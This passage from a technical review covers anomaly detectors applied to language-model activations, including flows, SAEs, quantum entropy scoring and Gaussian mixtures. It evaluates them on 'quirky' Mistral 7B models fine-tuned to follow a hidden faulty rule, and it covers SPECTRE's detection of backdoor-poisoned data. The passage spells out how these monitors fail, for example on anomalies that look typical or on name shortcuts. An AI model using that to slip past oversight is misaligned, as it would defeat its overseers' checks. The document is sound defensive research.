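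Breunig and colleagues prove that points deep inside a cluster have factors close to 1 if the reachability distances there are nearly equal, whether the cluster is sparse or dense. Suppose the trusted data consists of a sparse cluster at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 and a dense one at 100, 101, 102, 103 and 104. Inputs at 44 and 108 are both 4 units beyond the edge of a cluster. With $k=2$, the input at 44 gets a factor of only 1.13, because points in the sparse cluster are 10 units apart, while the input at 108 gets 3. An input at 70, in the empty space between the clusters, gets 11. A single Gaussian fitted to these ten points has mean 61 and standard deviation 42, so it has a higher density at 70 than at any of the trusted points, and a higher density at 108 than at the trusted point at 0.

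LOF with Euclidean distance does not divide activation deviations by the trusted variance, so a shift of ten standard deviations in a direction with little variance may hardly change the distances to the neighbours. A researcher can whiten the activations first, but that requires the covariance matrix that LOF otherwise avoids. High dimension also makes shifts harder to detect, even after whitening. In whitened Gaussian data with 4,096 dimensions, a shift of ten standard deviations increases the typical distance between an input and a trusted point by only about 0.6%. Normal and anomalous inputs would both have factors close to 1, and the threshold would have to come from held-back trusted inputs.

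Repeated activations can also break the formula. If a trusted point has at least $k$ exact duplicates, its average reachability distance is zero and its density is infinite. This can happen in a language model when many prompts begin with the same words and the detector uses a token position within those words. Breunig and colleagues suggest counting only neighbours at distinct locations.

LOF has to store every trusted activation, as Johnston and colleagues did for each layer. The covariance matrix for a Mahalanobis distance in 4,096 dimensions takes about 67 megabytes in 32-bit numbers, however many examples went into it. Storing 80,000 activations takes about 1.3 gigabytes per layer, and comparing a new input with all of them needs about twenty times as many multiplications as computing a Mahalanobis distance. With only 1,000 trusted examples, LOF needs less memory and fewer multiplications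 than the Mahalanobis distance.

Using LOF on the test batch would be risky, because more than $k$ similar anomalies can be one another's neighbours and get factors near 1. Kriegel, Kröger and Zimek (2009) make a similar point about clustering algorithms in their tutorial *Outlier Detection Techniques*, where they say that many similar abnormal objects look like a cluster.

### Isolation forests

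An isolation forest uses random splits instead of distances. Each tree repeatedly picks a coordinate and splits its data at a random cut-off between that coordinate's lowest and highest values, until the points are separated or the tree reaches a maximum depth. Points in sparse regions usually take fewer splits to separate, so a point that needs few splits on average across the trees gets a high anomaly score. The method assumes no particular shape for the distribution and stores only the splits.

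An isolation forest is weak as an online detector because all its cut-offs lie within the range of the trusted data. If the trusted points range from 0 to 4, inputs at 8 and 800 both follow the same path as the trusted point at 4. The trees also cover few coordinates. With the usual limit of eight splits per path, the 20 trees that EleutherAI used test at most 160 of the 4,096 coordinates in Mistral 7B's residual stream for any one input.

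### Normalising flows

A normalising flow is a learned invertible map $g$ that turns activations into vectors $z=g(x)$ with a simple distribution $p_Z$, the prior. The density of an activation follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$\log p_X(x)=\log p_Z(g(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right| .$$

The determinant measures how much the map stretches space around $x$. Whitening is a simple example of such a map, and combining it with a Gaussian prior gives the single-Gaussian model. A flow is more general because it can also bend space.

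Many flows consist of coupling layers. Each of these leaves one part of the vector unchanged and uses it to shift and scale the other part:

$$y_1=x_1,\qquad y_2=\bigl(x_2+t(x_1)\bigr)\odot e^{s(x_1)} .$$

Here $s$ and $t$ are the outputs of a neural network, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. The layer is easy to invert, and its log-determinant is the sum of the entries of $s$. Training adjusts the network to maximise the average log density of the training data.

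Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is standard normal, and the second is its square plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The point $(0,1)$ is the mean of this distribution, so its Mahalanobis distance is zero. But it is ten noise standard deviations from the curve that the trusted data follows. A coupling layer with $t(x_1)=-x_1^2$ and $s=\log 10$ straightens the curve and maps the point to $(0,10)$, where a standard normal prior gives it a very low density.

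EleutherAI used flows whose prior is a Laplace distribution with independent coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The negative log of the prior density is $\sqrt2\sum_i|z_i|$ plus a constant. One coordinate at 10 adds as much to this score as ten coordinates at 1 combined, whereas under a Gaussian prior it would add ten times as much as they do.

EleutherAI tried two scores. The first was the prior density of the transformed activation, which leaves out the determinant. (The later paper by Johnston and colleagues describes this score as the density of the activations under the flow, which would include the determinant.) The second was the transformed activation's Mahalanobis distance from the mean of the transformed trusted activations, using their covariance.

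The prior density and the Mahalanobis distance can give very different scores because EleutherAI trained the flows on the base version of Llama 3.1, before any quirky fine-tuning. If fine-tuning or the prompt format shifts all activations, even trusted inputs are far from the centre of the prior. The Mahalanobis distance adjusts for this shift because it uses the centre and spread of the trusted data. In EleutherAI's tests, the prior density did poorly, while the Mahalanobis distance did about as well as it did on raw activations.

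### High density for anomalous inputs

A more flexible density model is not necessarily a better detector. In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) trained a flow on ImageNet photographs and found that it assigned higher density to pictures of celebrities and house numbers than to ImageNet photographs. A flow trained on pictures of clothing likewise assigned higher density to handwritten digits than to clothing.

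They traced this to the way coupling layers increase the density. The log-determinant grows with $s$, but a large $s$ also magnifies whatever remains of $x_2$ after the shift, and large values are improbable under the prior. A large $s$ therefore increases the density overall only where $-t(x_1)$ predicts $x_2$ accurately. In images, the easiest way to predict a pixel is to copy its neighbours, and copying works for digits as well as for clothing. $s$ was largest in plain backgrounds and patches of one colour, which are common in digit images.

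Kirichenko and colleagues also found a less obvious mechanism. They divided images into a top and a bottom half and had successive layers predict one half from the other. A flow trained only on clothing reconstructed halves of digits almost perfectly, because the first layer had encoded information about the top half in the bottom half and the next layer decoded it.

Training does little to prevent this, because it measures density only on the training examples. Many models can score equally well on them while distributing the remaining probability very differently. The architecture determines which of these models training finds. Kirichenko and colleagues showed that flows can give one dataset high density and another low density when explicitly trained to do so, so the problem was not a lack of capacity. Restricting the networks that compute $s$ and $t$ improved detection, as did training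 flows on high-level image features instead of pixels.

The last result is encouraging for detectors that use activations, because activations are already high-level features. But activations may also contain correlations that hold for almost any text, much as neighbouring pixels are correlated in almost any image. A flow could learn these correlations and assign high density to an input even if the model processes it by an unusual mechanism.

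Even a perfect density model can miss anomalies, because a point can have high density without being typical. In a standard Gaussian with 4,096 dimensions, nearly all samples have a squared length close to 4,096, but the density is highest at the mean, where there are almost no samples. An anomaly that halves an activation's distance from the mean raises its log density by about 1,500, so the activation looks more normal than the trusted data. The Mahalanobis distance has the same problem. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), flows can assign anomalous data higher likelihoods than their training data when the anomalous data lie closer to the mean in low-variance directions that dominate the likelihood.

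One remedy is a typicality test, which flags inputs whose density is unusually high or unusually low. The test does not help when normal and anomalous inputs have the same range of densities. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) gives the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as an example.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features from a large dictionary. The top-k version, which Johnston and colleagues used, keeps a fixed number of the most active features for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Ideally, each feature represents one recognisable concept, so an unusual mechanism might show up as an unusual set of features.

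The diagonal Mahalanobis score treats the features as independent. If $f_j(x)$ is the strength of feature $j$, and $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j^2$ are its mean and variance on trusted data, the score is

$$\sum_j \frac{(f_j(x)-\mu_j)^2}{\sigma_j^2} .$$

If a feature never varies on trusted data, the detector must either add a small constant to the denominator or drop the feature. Ignoring correlations saves memory. For a dictionary of 100,000 features, the full covariance matrix has about five billion distinct entries, compared with 100,000 variances. But without correlations, the score cannot detect an unusual combination of features if each is at a normal strength.

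Johnston and colleagues' other score, which they call the $L_0$ distance, counts the features that are active on the new input but were never active on any trusted input. It ignores how strongly the features are active, so a weakly active new feature counts as much as a strongly active one. By contrast, a Gaussian with a pseudo-inverse gives no weight to new directions.

New features can also come from new subject matter or from a trusted set that is too small. A feature that is active on one normal input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of never appearing among 1,000 trusted inputs. If the dictionary contains 10,000 such features, a normal new input will activate, on average, between three and four that the trusted set lacks.

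EleutherAI suggested that features might not reveal which rule a quirky model is following, because the model might compute both the correct and the faulty answer for every prompt and choose between them only at the end. The active features could then be much the same whichever answer it gives. Another limitation is that EleutherAI's SAEs, like its flows, were trained on the base model, so the SAEs may have no features for a mechanism that fine-tuning introduced.

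### Reconstruction error

An ordinary autoencoder compresses an activation into a short code and then expands the code back to full size. Training on trusted data minimises the difference between the original and the reconstruction, and the same difference serves as the anomaly score:

$$r(x)=\lVert x-D(E(x))\rVert^2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The code is too short to store arbitrary activations, so the network has to exploit regularities in the trusted ones. An input that breaks those regularities should come out wrong.

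If the encoder and decoder are linear, training finds the leading principal components, and the error is the squared deviation in the other components. Nonlinear layers let the network learn curved patterns. In the earlier example, where the second coordinate is roughly the square of the first, a network whose code stores only the first coordinate can reconstruct trusted points with an error of about 0.01, but it reconstructs the point $(0,1)$ as $(0,0)$, an error of 1.

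Reconstruction error does not measure how far an input has moved along the learned pattern. Suppose two coordinates have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, and a linear autoencoder stores the position along the direction $(1,1)$. The point $(100,100)$ has a very large Mahalanobis distance but a reconstruction error of zero. If the code is too long, the network can also learn to copy almost any input, including anomalies.

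A variational autoencoder (VAE) addresses the first of these problems by making the code probabilistic. The encoder outputs a distribution $q(z\mid x)$ over codes, and the training loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid x)}\bigl[-\log p(x\mid z)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(z\mid x)\,\Vert\,p(z)\bigr).$$

With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance, the first term is the average squared reconstruction error, up to scaling and a constant. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution over codes is from a standard Gaussian prior. A detector can use the first term alone or the whole loss, which is an upper bound on $-\log p(x)$. With the whole loss, it could catch $(100,100)$, because that point's code would be far from the prior. But *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* points out that a VAE can also assign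 high likelihood to anomalous data.

### Quantum entropy

The offline scores again use Gaussians, but they add information from the test batch. The quantum entropy score comes from *SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021), a defence against poisoned training data. An attacker adds images with a trigger and a false label to the training set so that the trained classifier contains a backdoor. The defender examines the activations of all images with that label to find the poisoned ones, removes the suspicious images and retrains the classifier.

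An earlier defence, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), scored each example by its deviation along the direction of greatest variance in the mixed data. This works if the poisoned examples are the reason that direction has the greatest variance. Hayase and colleagues found that poisoned examples often differ from clean ones in a direction where clean activations vary little, so the direction of greatest variance is unrelated to the attack. Whitening with the clean data's covariance solves this, because clean data then has variance 1 in every direction and any variance above 1 must come from something other than clean data.

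Whitening has to use the covariance of the clean data. Whitening with the covariance of the mixed data gives every direction a variance of 1, including the one that separates the poisoned examples, so no direction stands out. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) makes this argument formally. In one of Hayase and colleagues' tests, with 125 poisoned images, their method found none without whitening, 51 after whitening with the mixed covariance, and 124 after whitening with a robust estimate of the clean covariance.

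Hayase and colleagues needed a robust estimate of the covariance because they had no trusted data. The number of examples needed for such an estimate grows with the square of the dimension, and they had about 5,000 per label in 4,096 dimensions, so they first reduced the data to at most about a hundred dimensions. EleutherAI's version, which it credits to Erik Jenner, uses the covariance of the trusted data instead.

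Let $\tilde h_i=S^{-1/2}(x_i-\mu)$ be the whitened test activations, with $\mu$ and $S$ from the trusted data, and let $\tilde\Sigma=\frac1n\sum_i\tilde h_i\tilde h_i^\top$. If the test inputs resemble the trusted ones, $\tilde\Sigma$ is close to the identity matrix $I$. An eigenvalue well above 1 marks a direction of excess variance. In Hayase and colleagues' formula, the score is

$$\tau_i=\frac{\tilde h_i^\top Q\,\tilde h_i}{\mathrm{Tr}(Q)},\qquad Q=\exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha(\tilde\Sigma-I)}{\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2-1}\right),$$

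where $\lVert\tilde\Sigma\rVert_2$ is the largest eigenvalue. With $\alpha=0$, every direction has the same weight and the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance divided by the dimension. As $\alpha$ grows, the score approaches the squared deviation along the leading direction alone. Hayase and colleagues used $\alpha=4$, which gives the leading direction a weight of $e^4\approx55$, a direction with half as much excess variance about 7, and a direction with none 1.

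Their experiments show why neither extreme is reliable. They split the poisoned images into one, two or three groups with a different trigger pixel each, and counted how many poisoned images remained after removing the highest-scoring examples:

| Poisoned images | $\alpha=0$ | $\alpha=2$ | $\alpha=4$ | $\alpha=8$ | $\alpha=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500, one trigger | 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 118 |
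| 250, two triggers | 69 | 40 | 30 | 49 | 97 |
| 62, three triggers | 22 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Scoring by the leading direction alone misses many poisoned images when there are 500, because a strong attack affects several directions. The Mahalanobis distance performs worst relative to the alternatives when the poisoned images are few and their effect is weak.

Dong, Hopkins and Li (2019) introduced quantum entropy scoring in *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection*, for outliers that look normal individually but together distort the mean or covariance. The entropy term in its derivation, which gives the score its name, spreads the weight over several directions so that different kinds of outliers can all contribute. They report that it does especially well compared with neighbourhood-based methods such as LOF when the normal data has equal variance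 in all directions and the outliers are varied. An approximate version takes time nearly proportional to the number of examples times the dimension, and they ran it on data with 8,192 dimensions.

The plain Mahalanobis distance detects a ten-standard-deviation shift along one direction in 4,096 dimensions with an AUROC of 0.78. If the batch correctly identifies that direction, and no other direction has excess variance, giving the shifted direction a weight of 55 raises the AUROC to above 0.9999.

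Whether a detector can identify the direction from the batch depends on the batch size $n$ and the share $\varepsilon$ of anomalies. If all anomalies shift by the same vector, with squared Mahalanobis length $m$, the variance in that direction rises from 1 to $1+\varepsilon m$. By a standard result on large random matrices, the leading direction of the batch carries information about the shift only if $\varepsilon m$ exceeds about $\sqrt{p/n}$. With 4,096 test inputs in 4,096 dimensions, this threshold is 1, so the shift must exceed about 1.4 standard deviations if half the batch is anomalous, and ten if only 1% is.

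The anomalies must also resemble each other, at least within groups. If they spread evenly over all directions, every eigenvalue rises by the same small amount and the score ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance. A harmless difference between trusted and test data can also distort the score. If all test questions are harder than the trusted ones, for example, difficulty may be the leading direction, and the score then gives it the most weight even though it is unrelated to the anomaly.

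SPECTRE was designed for settings where anomalies are rare and no trusted data is available. Johnston and colleagues note that in their own tests, anomalies are common and trusted data is available. EleutherAI's accounts differ on which data the detector could use. The first report and the paper describe an unlabelled batch of the hard test questions, whereas the later update describes easy questions answered by both rules. Using easy questions would be a stricter test, because the anomalous direction would have to carry over to hard ones.

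### Likelihood ratio and Gaussian mixture

The likelihood-ratio score fits one Gaussian to the trusted data and another to the whole test batch. It is high for inputs that are more probable under the second:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{trusted}}(x)}=\tfrac12\left[d^2_{\text{trusted}}(x)-d^2_{\text{test}}(x)\right]+\text{constant}.$$

Like the relative Mahalanobis distance, this score is a difference between two distances, so directions in which the batches have the same distribution cancel out. If half of a very large test batch has shifted by ten standard deviations in one of 4,096 directions, the cancellation raises the AUROC from 0.78 to above 0.9999.

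The batch has to be large, because the detector must estimate a second covariance matrix. If there are no more test inputs than dimensions, a Gaussian fitted with a pseudo-inverse usually gives every test input the same distance $d^2_{\text{test}}$. The ratio then ranks the inputs exactly as the ordinary Mahalanobis distance does. Johnston and colleagues had little data for the number of dimensions, so they first projected all activations onto the directions in which the trusted data varied. This makes the calculation possible, but it discards any anomaly that lies entirely in directions in which the trusted data did not vary.

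The test Gaussian also describes a mixture of normal and anomalous inputs, not the anomalies alone. The Gaussian mixture score is meant to separate the two groups. It starts from the same pair of Gaussians and alternates between two steps. First it computes the probability that each test input belongs to the second Gaussian rather than the first. Then it refits both Gaussians, weighting each input by these probabilities. When the values stop changing, the probability of belonging to the second Gaussian can serve as the anomaly score.

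In one dimension, suppose the trusted data has mean 0 and variance 1, and half of the test inputs have shifted to a mean of 4 with the same variance. A single Gaussian fitted to the test batch has mean 2 and variance 5. The log likelihood ratio of the test Gaussian to the trusted one is $-1.2$ for an input at 0 and 6.8 for an input at 4. If a two-Gaussian mixture separates the groups perfectly, its second Gaussian has mean 4 and variance 1, and the log ratio of that Gaussian to the trusted one is $4x-8$. The scores at 0 and 4 are now $-8$ and 8, twice as far apart as before.

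But suppose the batch also contains a single anomaly of a different kind, at $-4$. The Mahalanobis distance flags it as easily as an input at 4, and the likelihood ratio still gives it 3.6. The mixture gives it $-24$, which ranks it as more normal than an input at 0, because the second Gaussian describes only the common kind of anomaly. The mixture therefore relies on the anomalies forming one roughly Gaussian group with enough members to fit, and on normal test inputs staying close to the trusted data. If the normal inputs have shifted too, they may fit the second Gaussian better than the first, and the score will then separate new data from old instead of anomalous from normal.

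## Quirky language models on Mistral 7B

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) introduced the models and question sets that later work reused, and reported the first test of a Gaussian detector on them. The detector was almost perfect on most tasks, but it could succeed just by detecting a name in the prompt. EleutherAI made this shortcut harder to use and ran new tests on Mistral 7B with raw activations. Detection was still nearly perfect on arithmetic and on questions about cities, but much weaker on three tasks that involve understanding a text.

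### Two rules in one model

Mallen and colleagues wrote twelve sets of questions with two possible answers. Each question has a correct label and a second label that follows a faulty rule. The faulty rules imitate plausible mistakes rather than random errors. The researchers fine-tuned language models to give the correct label when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and the faulty one when it contained "Bob".

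In the addition dataset, each prompt states a sum followed by the name Alice or Bob, and the model answers "True" or "False". Alice's answer is "True" if the sum is correct, and Bob's is "True" if the stated result is the correct one with its first digit increased by one. For 231 + 54, Alice accepts 285 and Bob accepts 385. Both answer "False" to 283.

In the hemisphere dataset, the question is whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob says yes whenever the city's longitude is greater than zero, meaning it lies in the east. Both characters say yes for Tokyo, but Bob is right for the wrong reason, as in the vault example. Only Alice says yes for New York, and only Bob says yes for Sydney.

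The researchers fine-tuned eight base models separately on each dataset, producing 96 quirky models. They used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them.

Each question also has a difficulty. For addition, it is the size of the smaller number. For hemisphere, questions about less populous cities count as harder. For the three datasets with longer texts, difficulty is how badly the Pythia family of base models predicted the correct answer. The easiest quarter of each dataset counts as easy and the hardest quarter as hard.

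Mallen and colleagues fitted the detector only to Alice's easy questions, then measured how well it distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. This imitates cases where people can check a model's answers to easy questions but not hard ones. It also penalises a detector that flags anything unfamiliar, since Alice's hard questions are unfamiliar too.

### A Gaussian fitted to probe outputs

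The 2023 detector used the outputs of linear probes instead of raw activations. Mallen and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct answer to Alice's easy questions from the residual stream. For each question, they collected the outputs of all the probes into one vector. They fitted a Gaussian to the vectors from Alice's easy questions and used the Mahalanobis distance from it as the anomaly score.

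Mistral 7B has 32 layers, so this replaces 4,096 numbers per layer with 32 numbers in total. Detection becomes much easier if the anomaly affects those 32 numbers. A shift of five standard deviations gives an AUROC of 0.58 in 4,096 dimensions but 0.95 in 32, by the formula from the section on the Mahalanobis distance. But the detector cannot detect an anomaly that leaves the probes' predictions unchanged.

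The AUROC averaged about 0.94 over the five kinds of supervised probe and eleven datasets. (The researchers left out the twelfth, on city populations, because all its easy questions had the same answer.) With logistic-regression probes, the AUROC was above 0.99 on four of the five arithmetic datasets, on hemisphere, on the sentiment of product reviews, and on natural language inference (NLI), which asks whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. It was lower on three datasets where the models did not behave very differently for the two characters: 0.85 on regional capitals, 0.83 on the science questions of SciQ, and 0.78 on book authorship. No other kind of probe did better than 0.83 on SciQ.

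Disagreement between layers may partly explain why the detector worked. Mallen and colleagues found that probes in the middle layers usually kept predicting the correct answer on Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes followed the model's faulty output. On Alice's easy questions, the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a conflict between middle and late layers would break a correlation in the trusted data. But this can't fully explain an AUROC of 1.0, because the test also includes questions on which both characters give the same answer. The detector must have picked up something else that distinguished Bob's prompts.

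Mallen and colleagues tried the simplified relative Mahalanobis distance, which had outperformed the ordinary distance on harmful requests. Here it did worse than the ordinary distance, with an average AUROC of about 0.89 over the supervised probes. With logistic regression, its AUROC on NLI was 0.71, compared with 0.993 for the ordinary distance. Johnston and colleagues also got poor results from this score in preliminary experiments and did not pursue it. One possible reason is the weakness seen earlier with the point $(3,3)$. Probes at neighbouring layers predict the same thing, so their outputs should be strongly correlated, and an anomaly that pushes them all further in the same direction would get a more normal relative score.

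### The name as a shortcut

All trusted prompts in the 2023 test contained "Alice", and all anomalous ones contained "Bob". A detector could get a perfect score by flagging any name other than Alice, even though it was fitted without any Bob prompts. Activations related to the name would hardly vary in the trusted data, so a new name would produce a large Mahalanobis distance. The detector might also have flagged "Carol", even if the model answered Carol's questions correctly.

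To make the test harder, EleutherAI created 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The trusted data used the first four Alice-like names with easy questions, and the test data used the last twelve names of each kind with hard questions. Every test name was therefore new to the detector, so a detector that flagged all new names would do no better than chance.

The probe-based detector performed significantly worse with the new names. EleutherAI had expected it to be fairly unaffected, since a good probe should ignore which name appears. Johnston and colleagues made the same comparison for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's raw activations. On every dataset except modular addition, detection was no better with the new names, and in many cases much worse.

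Johnston and colleagues take this as support for their suspicion that the original detectors relied on the name. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new names would also lower the AUROC of a detector that never relied on the name. Using four names instead of one makes the trusted data more varied, and using twelve unseen names in the normal test inputs makes those inputs less like the trusted data.

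The change also leaves detectors a subtler shortcut. During fine-tuning, the model has to learn which names belong to which group, so its activations may encode the group even when it doesn't affect the answer. If the names in a group had something else in common, such as gender, a detector could use that instead.

### Results with raw activations

EleutherAI fine-tuned Mistral 7B on all twelve datasets and used the loss on held-out data to decide when to stop training. It excluded the capitals and authors datasets because the model began to overfit them before it learned to behave differently for Bob-like names. It then fitted detectors to the residual stream at many layers and combined each input's scores into one.

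The table below gives the aggregated AUROCs for the nine datasets with results for raw activations. The "leading components" column shows results for the Mahalanobis distance computed only along the top principal components of the trusted data.

| Dataset | Mahalanobis | LOF | Leading components | Quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| Subtraction | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
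| Multiplication | 1.000 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Modular addition | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.934 | 1.000 |
| Population | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.978 | 1.000 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.846 | 0.754 | 1.000 |
| Sentiment | 0.687 | 0.658 | 0.760 | 0.975 |
| SciQ | 0.595 | 0.619 | 0.367 | 0.637 |
| NLI | 0.568 | 0.513 | 0.673 | 0.814 |
| Average of the nine | 0.871 | 0.846 | 0.828 | 0.936 |

Three of these averages match EleutherAI's summary. For the leading components, the summary gives 0.796 instead of 0.828, and EleutherAI does not explain the difference.

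The detectors are less reliable than their averages suggest, because four of the nine datasets are arithmetic tasks that share the same faulty rule of raising the first digit by one. On the other five, the Mahalanobis distance averages only 0.768, LOF 0.725 and quantum entropy 0.885. Across all nine datasets, the Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on six and below 0.7 on the other three.

On the eight datasets that also appear in the 2023 test, the original detector with logistic-regression probes averages an AUROC of 0.970, and the Mahalanobis distance in the new test averages 0.855. The whole decline comes from sentiment, SciQ and NLI, where the AUROC fell by 0.31, 0.24 and 0.43. Besides the change of names, the tests differ in that the 2023 figures are averages over eight base models and use probe outputs instead of raw activations. EleutherAI's settings also specified prompts with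 varied wording, whereas the main 2023 tests used a single template per dataset.

All three weak datasets ask the model to interpret a text. In the sentiment dataset, Bob's answer depends on whether a review contains any of 2,000 positive words, and in the NLI dataset it depends on whether the second sentence contains a negation such as "not" or "never". The texts differ widely in subject, style and vocabulary, so the model's activations on them probably vary more than on short sums, which would make a shift of a given size harder to detect.

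The Mahalanobis distance beat LOF on eight of the nine datasets, usually by a small margin. Nearly two thirds of the difference in their averages comes from the hemisphere dataset. Johnston and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the AUROCs of the two scores across models, datasets and layers, so a dataset that is hard for one is nearly always hard for the other. An isolation forest at its best single layer also did well on arithmetic and population but was at chance on sentiment, SciQ and NLI.

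Keeping only the leading components improved detection on sentiment and NLI but made it much worse on hemisphere and SciQ. As with images, the best choice of components depended on the anomaly. On hemisphere, the AUROC fell from 0.988 to 0.754, so much of the evidence must lie outside the leading components.

EleutherAI tried 19 combinations of features and online scores, and the Mahalanobis distance on raw activations had the highest average. Picking the best of many detectors on the same test data tends to overstate its performance. The overstatement is probably small here, because this detector is the simplest and most obvious candidate. EleutherAI had set aside a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, as a check.

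Two methods that do not fit a distribution to trusted data did much worse. One was a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements. It reached 0.912 on population and 0.842 on hemisphere, but averaged only 0.642. The other measured how much the model's answer changed when each question was repeated with an inserted claim that one answer is "No". It averaged 0.506, about chance.

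### What the test batch adds

Quantum entropy, which uses the test batch to find the direction of the anomaly, raised the AUROC from 0.687 to 0.975 on sentiment and from 0.568 to 0.814 on NLI. It helped only slightly on SciQ.

EleutherAI's plots of the sentiment activations suggest why the batch was so useful there. At layer 16, the leading principal components partly separated the reviews by their correct answer, but did not separate Bob's prompts from Alice's or trusted examples from test examples. The anomaly was apparently a small shift, which is hard to detect without knowing its direction. If hard reviews look much like easy ones, most of the excess variance in the batch should come from the anomaly, and quantum entropy can find the shift's direction.

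The conditions were also favourable, because anomalies were common and all those in a dataset came from one faulty rule.

Other ways of using the batch worked less well. Quantum entropy had a higher per-layer mean AUROC than the likelihood ratio on all nine datasets. At layer 19, the scores for the likelihood ratio and the Gaussian mixture differ by at most 0.016 on any of the seven datasets they share. Johnston and colleagues report average AUROCs for Mistral of 0.828 for the likelihood ratio and 0.778 for the mixture, but their mixture results omit multiplication and modular addition, on which the likelihood ratio scored 1.000 at layer 19. The gap in averages is therefore weak evidence that the mixture's extra refitting is harmful.

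Refitting may have left the two Gaussians unchanged. In high dimensions, the estimated probability that an input belongs to the second Gaussian is usually very close to 0 or 1. If the harder questions and new names move all test inputs away from the trusted data, the first step assigns all of them to the second Gaussian. Refitting then gives the same two Gaussians, and the mixture score ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

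### Correct answers from the faulty rule

EleutherAI also split the test questions into those where the two characters' labels agree and those where they disagree. When the labels disagree, anyone who knows the correct answer can detect the faulty rule from the output. The "agree" questions more closely match the original problem of mechanistic anomaly detection, because the output is the same under both rules.

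The detectors did about equally well on "agree" and "disagree" questions. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.866 and 0.856 respectively, and quantum entropy averaged 0.926 and 0.964. On arithmetic and population, the Mahalanobis distance scored 1.000 on both kinds of question. These detectors therefore do not need a wrong answer to detect an anomalous prompt.

A high score does not show that a detector is detecting the faulty rule. Johnston and colleagues list modular addition as a dataset on which Mistral failed to learn to behave differently for the two groups of names, yet they report an AUROC of 0.999 for LOF and 1.000 for quantum entropy on it. The activations must have differed between the two groups even though the model's behaviour hardly did. The model may have learned to tell the groups apart without learning to treat them differently in its answers.

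If so, some of the near-perfect results on other datasets may also come from recognising the group of names rather than the computation that produces the answer. A useful control would be a model fine-tuned on the same names but with correct labels for both groups. If a detector could still separate the two groups, its AUROC on the quirky model would be little evidence that it detects the faulty rule.

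The name group is arguably part of the mechanism, since it determines which rule the model follows. A detector that reacts to it would still be useful when the rule changes, but would also raise false alarms whenever the model represented the name group without changing its rule.

### SciQ's reversed labels

Each SciQ prompt contains a passage, a science question and a proposed answer, and the task is to judge whether the answer is right. Bob says yes if the proposed answer appears in the passage. EleutherAI found that the correct response was "true" for over 95% of the easy questions and "false" for over 95% of the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues reported over 99% for both.

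The likely cause is the definition of difficulty, which for SciQ depends on how well the Pythia models predicted the correct response. If these models tended to predict yes regardless of the question, questions whose correct response was yes would have been rated easy. Sorting the questions by difficulty would then have largely sorted them by correct response.

The reversal can make Bob's answers look more normal than Alice's. In the trusted data, the model nearly always answers yes. On the hard questions, it should nearly always answer no for Alice. When Bob disagrees with her, he usually says yes, as the model does in the trusted data. On the "disagree" questions, the AUROC was 0.419 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.296 for LOF and 0.195 for the leading components. The leading components therefore separate the two groups fairly well, but they score Alice's answers as more anomalous than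 Bob's.

On SciQ, the Mahalanobis distance has an overall AUROC of 0.595, higher than its AUROC on either the "disagree" questions (0.419) or the "agree" questions (0.519). The overall AUROC can exceed both because it also compares anomalous inputs from one subset with normal inputs from the other, and the detector must have done better on those comparisons. The 0.595 therefore partly reflects differences between kinds of question and overstates how well the detector detects the faulty rule.

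However, reversed labels alone do not make a detector fail. According to Johnston and colleagues, Alice's easy population questions all had the answer "true" and her hard ones all had the answer "false". This happened because the dataset counts questions about large cities as easy, and large cities are more likely to have populations above the number in the question. The Mahalanobis distance still scored 1.000 on population, including on the "disagree" questions.

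SciQ may also have been hard because the models treated the two characters much alike. It was one of the datasets where they did so in the 2023 test, and detection was weaker there than on most others. EleutherAI used a different version of the dataset with more examples, so the earlier finding may not fully apply. Measuring how much each factor contributed would require a version of SciQ with balanced labels.

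### Two averages for the same detector

Johnston and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.816 for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, while EleutherAI's earlier report gives 0.871. Both give 0.846 for LOF, so LOF ranks first in Johnston and colleagues' paper and the Mahalanobis distance ranks first in EleutherAI's report.

The difference probably comes from how scores are combined across layers. The paper's per-dataset results include an aggregated AUROC for LOF, but those entries are blank for the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, and the paper gives the AUROC at layer 25 instead. These layer-25 figures average 0.836 over nine datasets. Leaving out one of the three datasets with a score of 1.000 gives 0.816, the figure in the paper's summary. This is only a reconstruction, since the paper does not explain how the average was calculated.

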